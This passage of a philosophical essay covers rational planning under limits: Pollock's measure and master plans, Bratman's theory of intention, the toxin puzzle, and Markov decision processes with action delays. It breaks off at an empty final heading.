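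Mullen favours an account on which trying is whatever an intention starts and sustains towards its goal. In his example, Mary secretly straps down Benny's right arm and tells him to raise it. Benny's trying consists of his nerves firing and his muscles contracting a little. On this account, anyone who can form the intention can usually make some attempt, so Pollock's P(can try A) would often be close to the probability of still having the intention.

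Linguistic work on "can" does not settle the matter. In *Agentive Modals*, Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) argue that "John can swim across the river" means that there is some practically available action such that, if John tries to do it, he swims across. This explains ability in terms of trying. We would still have to know which actions are practically available to someone to find out whether she is able to try.

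Suppose that in March the pianist has a free evening and a piano in front of her but no longer cares about the recital. If she still counts as able to practise, the measure assumes that she will, and learning the hard piece is worth 50. If her loss of interest makes her unable to try, the value of learning the piece falls as the chance that she will lose interest rises, much as it does on Hedden's view. Pollock says that beliefs, plans and resources can determine what someone can try to do, but he doesn't say whether motivation can.

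### Practice and the choice of plans

Pollock's measure takes as given the agent's chance of being able to try and her chance of success. But for anything that takes skill, both chances depend on what she does beforehand. The plan behind an attempt may consist of know-how, as in riding a bicycle. A person who cannot read music may be unable even to try to play from a score. Lessons would first enable her to try, and later make her attempts more likely to succeed.

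Valuing actions one at a time ignores how an earlier action can change the value of a later one. In the pianist's case, if doing nothing is worth 0, five months of practice valued by itself is worth −20, an unpractised attempt at the hard piece is worth 20, and playing the easy piece is worth 40. Practising therefore ranks last, even though practising and then attempting the hard piece is worth 50.

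Pollock uses cases with this structure to argue that plans are the proper objects of choice, and that single actions are rational only as parts of plans. In his example, an agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. Suppose each delivery is worth 10, the expected damage from overloading the truck is 6, and making a second trip subtracts 2. Carrying both loads at once is then worth 14, which is more than carrying only the gold or only the silver. An agent who compared only single trips would therefore overload the truck, even though making two trips is worth 18.

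To extend the measure to plans, Pollock has to say what trying to execute a plan involves. Someone who puts the kettle on, opens the cupboard and finds no tea has tried to make tea, even though she never poured the water. So an agent tries to execute the simplest kind of plan by trying the first step and then each later step, until she finishes or reaches a step she is unable to try.

The value of a plan is the sum of what each step adds to the steps before it. For the pianist, practising adds −20 and the attempt in June then adds 70, for a total of 50. Pollock also proves that if the background circumstances are statistically independent of the actions, the third step, for example, contributes what trying it would add if she could, multiplied by the probabilities that she can try the first step, that she can try the second after trying the first, and that she can try the third after trying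 both. So a long plan can lose much of its value even if each step is quite likely to be possible. With ten steps, each possible with probability 0.95 if she has tried the earlier ones, she has only a 0.6 chance of being able to try the last.

Plans can also include contingencies, such as "Go to the film if the buses are running, and otherwise read." This plan is better than planning only on the film or only on the book, as long as an evening with neither is worth less than the book. It deals with the filmgoer's case, provided he thinks of it.

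### Why there is no best plan

Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that outside small artificial problems there is usually no plan with the highest expected value, so the natural rule of choosing that plan usually cannot be applied.

Suppose an office robot has to copy a document and deliver it to one of two offices. Delivering it to office 1 is worth 10 and delivering it to office 2 is worth 8, so the robot should apparently choose office 1. But recharging the battery is worth 5, so delivering to office 2 and then recharging is worth 13. The robot does not need to make both deliveries, so this longer plan competes with the plan for office 1, and it has the higher value. Delivering to office 1 and then recharging has a higher value still, 15. Adding another errand to the plan for office 2 reverses the order again. If a plan is acceptable only when no competitor has a higher value, the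 robot may never be entitled to deliver the document.

Refusing to count plans that join unrelated errands would rule out the best plan for the truck, which joins two unrelated deliveries.

Another solution is to compare only universal plans, which prescribe what to do in every possible situation for the rest of the agent's existence, so nothing can be added to them. Savage considered this and found it absurd. Pollock calculates that an agent able to distinguish only 300 features of the world, each either present or absent, would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations. That is about 10⁹⁰, far more than the estimated 10⁷⁸ elementary particles in the universe.

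He also describes a puzzle with 300 blocks on a table, each with a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. Every block removed earns 100 dollars, and every push costs two. Half the blocks, on average, are greasy, and the arm removes a greasy one only one time in ten. The player has 300 chances to push a button, and may pay a dollar between them to see which blocks are left. Everyone Pollock asked soon found the best plan, which is to push each button once and never look. Each push then gains 53 dollars on average. A second push at the same block would gain only 2.50, because any block still there must be greasy. Yet when Pollock surveyed the planning programs of the time, none could solve the problem, and most could not even represent it.

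The blocks problem is good evidence that an agent can find the best plan without listing every situation. It is weaker evidence against ranking plans, since it has a best plan and people find it. It also shows that a short rule can cover an enormous number of situations. Pollock grants that such a rule works when the world is regular enough, but he doubts that the world is regular enough for an agent such as a robot exploring another planet.

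Pollock had already made a similar objection to Markov decision processes, which model repeated choice using states, actions and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. In *Locally Global Planning* (2000), he says that this approach gets the logic of planning almost right because it evaluates a complete policy, but he bet that it would never be practical in even moderately complex environments. He also saw no principled date at which planning should stop, although goals and losses late in an agent's life could decide which policy is best.

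### Improving a master plan

Pollock replaces the search for the best plan with a process of improvement. At any time, an agent's master plan combines all the small plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. A master plan is far smaller than a universal plan. Thirty plans of ten steps each give 300 instructions, while a universal plan for the same 300 conditions would need at least 2³⁰⁰. Pollock thinks it makes sense to compare master plans by expected value because a master plan contains everything the agent currently plans to do.

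His rule is that it is rational to make a change C to the master plan M if and only if

EV(M changed by C) > EV(M)

The pianist might first plan to play the easy piece, which is worth 40 more than nothing. If she then considers practising for the hard piece instead, switching plans would add another 10. If she had also agreed to work in the evenings, she would have to account for that commitment when calculating the change, since it would leave her less time to practise.

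A change may remove and add several plans at once, and sometimes only such a change is an improvement. An agent who plans to carry the gold and silver together would do worse if she switched to carrying only the gold or only the silver. She does better only if she replaces the single trip with both separate trips in one step.

Pollock distinguishes his rule from Herbert Simon's "satisficing", in which an agent sets a threshold and accepts a plan that reaches it. With a threshold of 35, the pianist would take the easy piece and be content with it even after she noticed something better. With a threshold of 45, she would reject the easy piece even though it was the best plan she had found. Under Pollock's rule, she would adopt the easy piece provisionally and switch when she found the better plan.

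All this is feasible only if she can work on one small plan at a time, and Pollock states four assumptions under which she can. He assumes that roughly drafted plans usually have positive value, and that the value of two merged plans is usually the sum of their separate values. He also assumes that an agent can detect the exceptions with a reasonable amount of thought, and that it can often repair a conflict without planning everything again. Pollock calls his sketch of such a program tentative, and he had not built the program.

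### Morton's objections

Pollock's *Thinking about Acting* (2006) presents the measure and the theory of plans together as an account of how agents with limited memory and computing power should decide. In his review of the book, the philosopher Adam Morton doubts that the theory suits such agents, because an agent who allows for her own limits has to estimate what she will be able to try and how each plan affects the rest. This is more complicated than the idealised calculation it replaces. Someone choosing a paperback at an airport would apparently have to place each book in a structured plan and then compare those plans within an outline of a large part of her life.

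Morton concedes that this is partly unfair, because Pollock argues at each stage that the work is manageable, and he leaves the overall plan of a life loose and incomplete. But Morton finds no justification for calculating so carefully about small plans and so loosely about the direction of a whole life. Pollock argues that each part of the procedure uses the agent's resources well, but it doesn't follow that the whole procedure does. An agent could make a long series of sound local improvements to a plan that she should have abandoned.

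Pollock's second assumption, that small plans normally combine without trouble, is his main protection against this. Morton agrees that they often do but expects many exceptions. He says the compromise should be judged by whether it produces more bad results than other compromises would, and that Pollock's general argument cannot show that it doesn't. Showing this would require comparing how different procedures perform.

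Morton's last objection is that people make mistakes. A procedure may save memory and time but be hard to carry out correctly, and he suspects that the procedures that save the most are often the most error-prone. He therefore distinguishes procedures that would solve our problems if we followed them from procedures we would do well to try to follow. Pollock seems to be offering the first kind. But Pollock himself argued, in the boulder case, that we should evaluate the attempt, including what happens if it fails, and the same argument applies to attempts to follow his theory.

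## The view that intentions are commitments

Pollock's rule for improving a master plan identifies which changes are worth making, but not how often an agent should look for them. A pianist who compared the hard piece with every alternative each evening would have little time left to practise. In Michael Bratman's theory of planning, intentions deal with this problem because someone who intends to do something later treats whether to do it as settled and thinks mainly about how.

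### What an intention adds to a preference

Intentions have to fit together in a way that desires don't. A pianist may want to spend her April evenings at the piano and also want to spend them at a well-paid job. She can rationally want both, but she can't rationally intend both. This is a difficulty for philosophers who hold that intentions are only combinations of beliefs and desires. *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?* (Mintoff, 2002) takes one such account from Robert Audi. On this account, a person intends to do something if she thinks it likely that she will and wants to do it more than anything else.

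Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, illustrates the difference with his plan to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. Given this plan, he has to work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. He has also arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules out the afternoon limousine. That leaves a taxi or a bus after the meeting, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost. He can still compare expected utilities, but only among the options that fit his earlier intentions, whereas Savage and Jeffrey take the list of options as given.

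Bratman holds that a person's plans must be consistent with each other and with her beliefs, and that she must work out the means in time to carry them out. He gives two reasons for forming intentions early. People may have little time to think when the moment to act arrives, and they need to coordinate with others and with their own later activities. If the pianist settles on the hard piece in January, the organiser can print the programme and the pianist can turn down work that would fill her evenings.

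The first reason depends on human limits. *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality* (van Hees and Roy, 2007) uses decision trees to argue that an agent who could work out, without time or effort, what to do at every future point would have no use for an unfinished plan. For such an agent, intentions would mainly break ties between equally good plans.

People have limited knowledge as well as limited time, so they do better to leave most plans unfinished at first. Bratman developed this point with two artificial intelligence researchers, David Israel and Martha Pollack (not to be confused with John Pollock), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. They observe that a plan may leave some hours of the day unassigned, or may settle on an end and leave the means open. For example, someone may decide to buy a book before deciding which route to take to the shop or which credit card to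 use.

Someone who plans to learn a skill usually has to leave the means open. In January the pianist doesn't know which passages will give her trouble, so a detailed timetable for May would be guesswork. She only needs to plan enough to begin, for example by choosing a teacher and setting aside some evenings. She can then use what she learns in the first weeks of practice to plan the next ones.

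### An architecture for limited agents

Bratman and colleagues turn the theory into a design for an artificial agent that must reason while its surroundings change. Most planning programs of the time computed a plan on the assumption that the world would stand still until they had finished. The new design gives the agent beliefs, desires and adopted plans, together with a library of recipes, which are beliefs about which actions produce which effects. Its reasoning has five parts, which we can illustrate with the pianist:

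1. A means-end reasoner takes each unfinished plan and proposes ways of filling it in, such as weekly lessons or a recorded course. It can run at any time, but it must run before the lack of means threatens the plan.
2. An opportunity analyser makes proposals in response to changes in the surroundings, whether or not they serve an existing plan. The offer of an evening job would come in here.
3. A compatibility filter discards proposals that clash with existing plans, so a job on practice evenings would normally go no further.
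4. An override mechanism, running alongside the filter, checks each proposal against a set of conditions for reopening a plan. If the job paid well enough to meet one of them, the agent would suspend the plan to practise and weigh it against the job.
5. A deliberation process compares the options that remain, and the agent adds the best one to its plans as a new intention.

The filter saves effort only if it is much quicker than deliberation. Bratman and colleagues therefore suggest simple tests, such as whether two actions would overlap in time. They accept that a simple filter may let through some proposals that clash with existing plans and block some that don't.

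Getting the override right is harder. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reopens a plan in response to an incompatible proposal, and bold when it carries on regardless. They imagine a robot, Rosie, that sets off to mend a computer terminal by replacing the tube in its screen:

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is off | Reconsiders and turns it up | Caution pays, because a new tube costs far more |
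| Repairing the old tube would be slightly better | Reconsiders and repairs it | Caution doesn't pay, because the comparison takes more time than it is worth |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | Caution doesn't pay, because the plan stays the same |
| There is a spare tube on site, but it is inferior | Uses the tube it brought | Boldness pays |
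| The spare is slightly better and the comparison would be easy | Uses the tube it brought | Boldness doesn't pay |
| The spare is slightly better but the comparison would hold up important work | Uses the tube it brought | Boldness pays |

Ideally, Rosie would reconsider only in the first and fifth cases. But to do this reliably, it would need to know the outcome of its deliberation before starting, and then it might as well switch plans without deliberating. Any setting of the override is therefore a compromise. If tubes are expensive, Rosie may be sensible to reconsider whenever there is an alternative to using one, though it will sometimes waste time deliberating about an old tube that needed replacing anyway.

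### How often to reconsider

Morton's objection to Pollock was that only a comparison of procedures could show which compromise works well. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared procedures in their 1991 paper *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*. Their simulated agent moved about a grid on which holes appeared at random and later vanished. Each hole was worth a number of points, which the agent collected if it reached the hole in time. The agent's effectiveness was its score divided by the maximum it could have scored. The boldest agents finished their current plan before making another, while the most cautious reconsidered after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and how long planning took.

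When the world changed slowly, the bold agents were more effective, because the cautious ones spent time reviewing plans that were still good. When it changed quickly, the cautious agents tended to do better, since they noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared or a better one had appeared. Faster planning also favoured the cautious agents.

How often an agent should reconsider its plan depends partly on how long planning takes. Suppose a hole is eight steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes two. A bold agent, which plans only once, arrives after 10 units. A cautious agent, which plans before every step, needs 24, and the hole may have vanished by then. If planning takes only 0.1 units, the times are 8.1 and 8.8, so the cautious agent can reconsider before each new step with very little delay.

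The experiment supports the claim that how committed an agent should be depends on its surroundings. It is less informative about learning a skill, because an agent that abandons one hole can head for another at once and loses only the steps it has taken. Nobody else relies on the agent's plans, so the game leaves out one of Bratman's two reasons for having intentions.

Computer scientists have also tried to calculate when thinking is worth the time it takes. In *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, Schut and Wooldridge (2002) review three approaches. Continuous deliberation scheduling divides the available time among procedures whose answers improve the longer they run. In discrete deliberation scheduling, the agent decides at each moment whether to think or act by comparing the expected value of each. The bounded optimality approach is to find the agent that would do best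 among those that can reason fast enough on the available hardware.

Discrete scheduling might work like this for the pianist. She thinks an hour spent reviewing her plan has a 0.1 chance of turning up an alternative worth 10 more than the plan. The expected gain is 1, so if an hour of practice is worth 2 to her, she should practise. If her wrist starts to hurt and the chance rises to 0.5, the expected gain is 5 and she should review the plan.

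These estimates take thought too. Savage, in a passage that van Hees and Roy quote, suspected that any formal attempt to treat calculation as an act to be decided on would lead to an endless regress. A fixed filter avoids this because it doesn't require a fresh calculation each time. In Roy's *Commitment-Based Decision Making for Bounded Agents*, the filter is an adjustable number p, and the agent considers only options that give at least a probability p of reaching its goal. If the pianist sets p at 0.6, she will consider five months of full practice, which gives her a 0.7 chance of success, but not an evening job that would cut her chance to 0.5, however well it pays.

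Filtering may remove a gamble that is needed to measure utilities, such as the one between Cardiff and Amsterdam. The standard proof that a consistent chooser maximises expected utility then no longer applies, except in some special cases, as Roy shows.

### Keeping an intention that a review would overturn

Donald Davidson, another philosopher of action, compared an intention to an "interim report" on what seems best so far. If an intention is only that, an agent has no reason to keep to it once her view of the situation changes. Bratman argues that this leaves out the time and effort it takes to reopen a question. He imagines that he has chosen a play over a piano concert and learns on the way to the theatre that he could also hear a string quartet. Suppose the quartet would be worth 2 more to him than the play, but working this out and rearranging the evening would lower the value of his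 evening by 3. If he reconsidered, he would switch to the quartet and end up 1 worse off than if he had kept to his plan.

People usually decide whether to reconsider an intention by habit rather than calculation, and Bratman evaluates these habits by their long-term effects. If a person's habits of reconsideration serve her rational desires well enough over time, it is reasonable for her to keep an intention because of them. If it was also reasonable to form the intention, it is reasonable to act on it. This can be true even when reconsidering would have led her to do something else.

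She also has reason to have fairly firm habits because they help with coordination. A friend who knows that she rarely cancels will be more willing to arrange lunch with her. Someone starting to write a book can justify early sacrifices more easily if she knows that she won't treat every difficulty as a reason to reconsider the project. The same is true of the pianist during her first months with the hard piece.

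A familiar objection to rule utilitarianism, the moral theory that we should judge rules by their consequences and acts by the rules, also applies here. J. J. C. Smart objected that if someone accepts the rule of keeping promises only for its good consequences, and can see that breaking a particular promise would have better ones, keeping it is "superstitious rule-worship". An agent who sticks to a plan out of a generally useful habit, when the plan is plainly no longer worth following, seems to make a similar mistake.

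Bratman accepts the objection and limits his theory to avoid it. Someone must reconsider when it is obvious to her that doing so would be worthwhile and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement. Whether she should reconsider depends on her habits only in less obvious cases.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which an agent would benefit from a much firmer commitment than this. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention at midnight. If you have it, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, and you can keep it without drinking the toxin.

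The offer is harder to accept than it looks. You can't plan to form the intention, collect the money and then change your mind, because if you plan to change your mind, you don't intend to drink. And you can't expect to go through with it, because by the afternoon drinking will only make you ill for a day. The contract also rules out tricks such as hypnosis, and anything that would give you a separate reason to drink, such as a legal penalty for failing to.

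Kavka concludes that we cannot intend things at will, any more than we can believe them at will. Our intentions depend on our reasons for acting, and here you have an excellent reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* discusses a strict version of this explanation, on which someone who deliberates can form an intention only by considering reasons for the intended act. Several philosophers object that people can also rationally form an intention because of the benefits of having it.

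Mintoff cites an example from Howard Sobel that seems to show that you can intend to do something without having a reason to do it. Someone offers you a nickel now if you intend to hand him the red pencil in five minutes, whether or not you then do. It seems easy to form that intention and take the nickel. Kavka's own wording is more cautious than the strict version and allows this case. He says only that you cannot intend to act without a reason when you have substantial reasons not to, and handing over a pencil is hardly any trouble.

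Van Hees and Roy treat forming an intention as a move in a decision tree and find a conflict between two requirements. The first is that an agent who plans to form an intention to drink the toxin must also plan to drink it. The second is that the agent's plan should have the highest expected value. In the toxin case, the plan with the highest expected value is to form the intention and then not drink, which breaks the first requirement. They prove that whenever an agent can choose to form an intention and payoffs can depend on the intention itself, there are possible payoffs for which no plan meets both requirements.

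More ordinary cases have the same structure as the eccentric billionaire's offer. Suppose a teacher gives the pianist free lessons in January because she sincerely agrees to accompany his choir all summer. By June she has had the lessons, and the rehearsals are only a burden. Leaving aside the moral force of her promise, does she have any reason to turn up?

### Resolute choice and the charge of stubbornness

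Edward McClennen and David Gauthier both think that a rational agent can follow through in such cases. McClennen changes the puzzle slightly, so that the machine also tests whether you would act on your intention. If the money is worth 100 and the illness subtracts 10, someone who will drink gets 90 and someone who won't gets nothing. You could get 100, by taking the money and skipping the drink, only if the machine made a mistake.

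McClennen's "resolute" chooser adopts the plan at midnight and drinks the toxin in the afternoon, even though by then it would be better not to drink. She does so because she follows a general policy of sticking to such plans, and the policy benefits her. McClennen presents this as an extension of Bratman's own theory. He argues that if firm habits are reasonable because they help a person coordinate with her later selves, they should be reasonable here too.

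Gauthier applies his test to the particular commitment: as Mintoff quotes him, it is rational to keep a commitment if doing so makes one's life go better than it would have gone without any commitment. Drinking passes this test because it yields 90, compared with 0 for making no commitment. The ordinary comparison in the afternoon favors not drinking, which would yield 100 instead of 90.

Bratman thinks that drinking would be a kind of habit-worship in a person who reflects on why she has the habit, since she values it for what it brings her and can see that this particular act brings her nothing. The reply is that this is not mere stubbornness, because McClennen's and Gauthier's theories both allow for changes of mind. McClennen's policy applies only where the earlier and the later self can both reasonably expect to benefit from it. If she learns at noon that the toxin is lethal, drinking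 would leave her worse off than if she had never made the commitment, so Gauthier's test no longer supports it. A stubborn person would drink anyway. The only fact the resolute chooser refuses to be moved by is one she had already taken into account at midnight, that the drink would bring her no further benefit.

This is a good reply to the charge of stubbornness, but it does not explain how an intention can give someone a reason to drink. Sobel, quoted by Mintoff, suggests that on Gauthier's view intentions make actions rational as if by magic. He thinks a person might instead make a decision irrevocable by sheer will, just as she might handcuff herself to the stove to avoid answering the door. Drinking would then be rational because she could do nothing else. Mintoff answers that such a state would not be an intention, because she could not reconsider it or reason from it about how to carry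 it out.

*Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele 1996) criticises both McClennen's and Gauthier's accounts of how rationally forming an intention is connected to rationally acting on it. The calculation shows that resolute people do better when a reliable machine rewards them for being resolute, but it doesn't follow that drinking is the better act once the money is secured. Bratman draws a similar distinction for artificial agents. A designer who wants a robot to do well over its lifetime can build in a resolute policy if that works best, without having to justify the policy again when the time comes to drink the toxin.

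### New information, lapses and changed preferences

Kavka's drinker learns nothing new between midnight and the afternoon. In ordinary life, people abandon plans for several reasons, and a theory of commitment should not treat them all alike. Suppose the pianist stops practising in March.

If she learns that an injury will keep her from playing the hard piece by June, then on Bratman's theory she has to reconsider, because she cannot rationally intend what she believes she can't do. Less drastic news, such as a slight rise in the price of lessons, gives her some reason to reconsider, and her habits will usually determine whether she does.

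She may instead have let the plan lapse. Perhaps she was busy with other things in the evenings, as Pollock's shopper was in the afternoon, and never decided to stop. Since she has not rejected her plan, she has made no decision that could be criticised under a theory of reconsideration. Bratman expects an intention to control what a person does when she sees that the time has come, so she needs a reminder.

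Her preferences may also have changed without her learning anything new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes how this can happen merely because a reward has come closer. Suppose she divides the value of any reward by one plus the number of days she must wait for it. An evening off is worth 10, and the progress from practising is worth 30 but comes five days later. Ten days before the evening, the time off has a discounted value of about 0.9 and the progress about 1.9, so she plans to practise. When the evening comes, the values are 10 and 5, and she would rather rest.

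Bratman's account of habits assumes that the agent's basic desires stay the same while her beliefs change, so it is not designed for this case. If it seems obvious to her that evening that resting is better, his rule appears to require her to reconsider, unless she has reason to distrust her judgement. Hinchman (2017) states the underlying problem, which is that it is hard to see why the agent's perspective when she acts should not determine what is rational for her then. Hinchman answers that someone who forms an intention expects to be "swept along" later by a story in which she understands herself as taking part.

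Bratman offers a different answer in a later paper, *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*. Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending* that Bratman finds resolute choice too restrictive, because it can stop people from responding to a new ranking of their options. But he also rejects the "sophisticated" alternative, which cannot explain why a person should sometimes keep to a plan despite her current ranking. He proposes asking whether she would later regret abandoning the plan. In June, the pianist would be glad if she had practised and sorry if she had not, so she should resist a passing wish to rest. Someone who has already received the million would not regret failing to drink the toxin. If the pianist had stopped caring about recitals for good, she would not regret giving up when June came, and doing so would be an ordinary change of mind.

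It can be difficult to tell new information from a changed preference, especially while learning a skill, because people also learn what practising is like. In January, the pianist expected the second half of her practice to be a burden of 10. Counting only what lay ahead in March, finishing would then be worth 60 (0.7 × 100 − 10), against 40 for switching to the easy piece. If she discovers that the burden of the remaining months will be 35, finishing is worth only 35 and she should switch. One test is whether she would have chosen differently in January if she had known what she knows now. She would have picked the easy piece if she had known the true burden, but a warning that she would feel like resting on some evening in March would not have changed her choice. A tired person may be unable to tell which has happened, and she has good reason to leave the question until the morning.

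## The view that delay belongs in the description of the state

A pianist who decided in January to practise through the spring is in a different situation in March from one who decided nothing, even if the two play equally well. Bratman explains the difference by how the first pianist reasons from her plans. Engineers who design controllers for robots and vehicles take a more literal approach and count a command that has been sent but has not yet taken effect as part of the current state. They can then use the expected utility formula unchanged.

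### Markov decision processes

The engineers' usual model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process, which Pollock considered and thought impractical. It has five parts:

- a set S of states the surroundings can be in
- a set A of actions
- the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s
- the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, by which we multiply a reward once for each step the agent must wait for it

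A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 that is two steps away counts as 8.1. The value V(s) of being in state s and choosing well from then on satisfies

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states. This is the expected utility formula again, with an immediate reward and the value of the next state in place of a final outcome. In such a process the agent can do as well as possible with a fixed policy, which always prescribes the same action in the same state.

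The model does not require action omnipotence. Its actions are commands, like those Schwarz's robot sends to its motors, and their effects are probabilistic.

The model requires that the present state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and reward, whatever happened earlier. Whether this is true depends on what the modeller includes in the state.

### Adding the pending actions

Suppose the water in a shower is at 30 degrees and the bather wants it at 38. At each step she can turn the tap up, turn it down or leave it alone, and each turn changes the temperature by four degrees. If the water responds by the next step, she can follow a fixed policy of turning the tap up whenever the water is below 38 and down whenever it is above.

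Now suppose each turn takes effect three steps after she makes it, and she feels the change one step after that. Under the same policy, she feels 30 degrees at steps 0, 1, 2 and 3, then 34 degrees at step 4, and turns the tap up every time. By the time the water feels right she has made five turns, and it keeps getting hotter until it reaches 50 degrees.

The present temperature alone no longer determines what is likely to happen next. Water at 30 degrees will soon be at 38 if two upward turns have yet to take effect, but it will stay at 30 if no turns are pending.

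The standard solution is to add the pending actions to the state. In *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (Derman, Dalal and Mannor, 2021), an action the agent chooses at time t takes effect at time t + m. The enlarged state consists of the present state and the m pending actions. At each step the oldest pending action takes effect, the others move up one place, and the newly chosen action joins the end of the queue. The enlarged state and the new action determine the probabilities of the next enlarged state, so the result is an ordinary Markov decision process with no delay. Its best fixed policy is also the best way to act in the original problem. The bather who accounts for the queue, for example, turns the tap up twice and then leaves it alone.

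The cost is the number of states. With |S| original states and |A| actions, a delay of m steps gives

|S| × |A|^m

enlarged states. With 100 states, 4 actions and a delay of 3, that is 100 × 4³ = 6,400. With a delay of 10 it is about 105 million. A standard method called policy iteration finds the best policy by repeatedly evaluating the current one and improving it wherever it can. Derman and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of rounds it needs, and the limit grows exponentially with the delay. When they applied the enlarged state to simulated mazes, the computer ran out of memory at delays of more than 15 steps.

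The same method covers delays in seeing as well as in acting. Whether a driver sees the road half a second late or the brakes respond half a second late, the car brakes on information half a second old. Derman and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the two kinds of delay are equivalent.

### Can the agent do without the queue?

Derman and colleagues propose a way to avoid the larger state. They claim to prove that an agent can do as well as possible by basing each choice on the original state alone, as long as its policy can change from one step to the next. They also report that a fixed policy can do worse.

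Both claims hold in the shower example. The policy "turn the tap up at steps 0 and 1, then leave it" brings the water to 38 degrees as soon as possible without referring to the queue. No fixed policy based on temperature alone can do this, because the water feels the same at steps 1 and 2 but the bather has to act differently. The step number can replace the queue here because anyone who knows the policy and the step can work out which turns have yet to take effect.

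To prove the general claim, Derman and colleagues start with any policy that uses the whole history and construct a replacement for it. At each step and in each state, the replacement chooses each action as often as the original would on average across all the histories that lead to that state at that step. They argue that the two policies produce the same pattern of states and actions.

But averaging over histories can lose information when chance is involved, and a small example suggests that the claim is too strong. Suppose commands to a rover take one step to arrive. Its camera first shows a glint on the left or the right, with equal probability, and the operator sends "left" or "right". Half the time, there is a rock sample on the side of the glint when the command arrives. The rover then earns 1 if the command steers it towards the sample, and the mission ends either way. The other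 half of the time, the camera shows bare ground, and the command takes the rover into the left or the right valley. The operator has to send a second command while the picture still shows bare ground. This command earns 1 only if it matches the valley.

An operator who follows the glint and remembers her first command earns 1 every time. An operator who uses only the current picture and the clock can expect 0.75 at most. She can follow the glint, which collects every sample but leaves her guessing the valley, or always send "left", which lets her know the valley but misses half the samples.

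The proof assumes that the action taking effect at a given moment is independent of the state at that moment. This is false for an operator who follows the glint, because the sample's position and her commands both depend on where the glint was. A sample on the left is therefore more likely when she has just sent "left". So the queue can be worth keeping even when the policy may change over time.

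### Predicting the state at execution

Derman and colleagues' algorithm, Delayed-Q, does use the queue. It applies a predictive model to the present state, once for each pending action, to estimate the state when the new action will take effect. It then chooses an action as if that state had already arrived. When the bather's water is at 30 degrees and two upward turns are pending, the estimate is 38, so she should leave the tap alone. The agent makes m predictions at each choice and needs no table covering every possible queue.

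They tested Delayed-Q on mazes, on two physical tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, and on eight Atari video games, with delays of up to 25 steps. They compared it with an algorithm that ignored the delay and another that used the enlarged state. Delayed-Q did best in 39 of 42 experiments. This is some evidence against Pollock's bet that such methods would never be practical in even moderately complex environments, since a neural network can estimate the value of a game image without anyone listing all the possible images. But in the Atari tests Delayed-Q used the game simulator to predict the next state, so those tests are better evidence that good predictions help than that an agent can learn to make them.

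How much a delay costs depends on how predictable the surroundings are. Derman and colleagues work this out for a problem with two states. At each step the state switches with probability p, whatever the agent does, and the agent earns 1 if its action matches the state. When p is at least 0.5, the best fixed policy earns on average

[1 + (2p − 1)^m] / 2

per step. If p is 0.9, the agent earns 1 without a delay, 0.9 with a delay of one step, about 0.76 with three and about 0.55 with ten. Guessing would earn 0.5. If the state is certain to switch at every step, even a long delay costs nothing, because the agent can count the switches.

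Liotet (2023), in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, proves more generally that longer delays lower the best return an agent can attain. (Reinforcement learning is the study of how agents learn from rewards to choose well in such processes.) A longer delay cannot help, because an agent with a short delay could always copy one with a long delay by ignoring its most recent observations.

A single prediction of the state can also mislead an agent. Derman and colleagues describe an object that starts at the centre of a line and tends to keep moving in whichever direction it first drifts. After a long delay it will probably be far to the left or far to the right, but by symmetry its expected position is still the centre. An agent that relied on this estimate would choose the action suited to the centre, where the object is least likely to be.

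### Random delays and a world that keeps moving

Many delays vary, and a message sent over a network may arrive early, late, after a more recent message, or not at all. If the agent learns which commands have arrived, the state can include that information. If it knows only how likely each delay is, it can average over the possibilities, as it does with any other uncertainty. A learned method may cope with delays somewhat different from the one it trained on. Derman and colleagues trained Delayed-Q with a delay of ten steps and found that it still worked with delays of five to fifteen, because its model predicts one step at a time.

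The agent's own thinking is another source of delay. Liotet gives the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which took more than 30 seconds to choose its first move. The game limits the total time for thinking, so slow computation can be harmful, but AlphaGo still had plenty of time left. A Go board stays the same while a player thinks, but in "real-time" reinforcement learning the surroundings change while the agent thinks. Liotet cites a proof that such problems are equivalent to problems with delay. So the question of how much time an agent should spend reviewing its plans, which Kinny and Georgeff studied with holes on a grid, can also arise within a Markov decision process.

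Researchers in robotics have worked intensively on this since 2025, because the large neural networks that now control many robots compute slowly compared with how fast the objects they handle can move. *Mind the Execution Gap* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods. In real-time chunking, which Kevin Black, Manuel Galliker and Sergey Levine published in 2025, the robot carries out one short series of actions while it computes the next, and keeps the actions it is already committed to. FutureRTC, from 2026, predicts the state or observation that will be current when the new series begins. To handle random delays that the agent cannot observe, ACDA, also from 2026, sends a table of alternative actions for different possible delays.

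### When issued and applied actions differ

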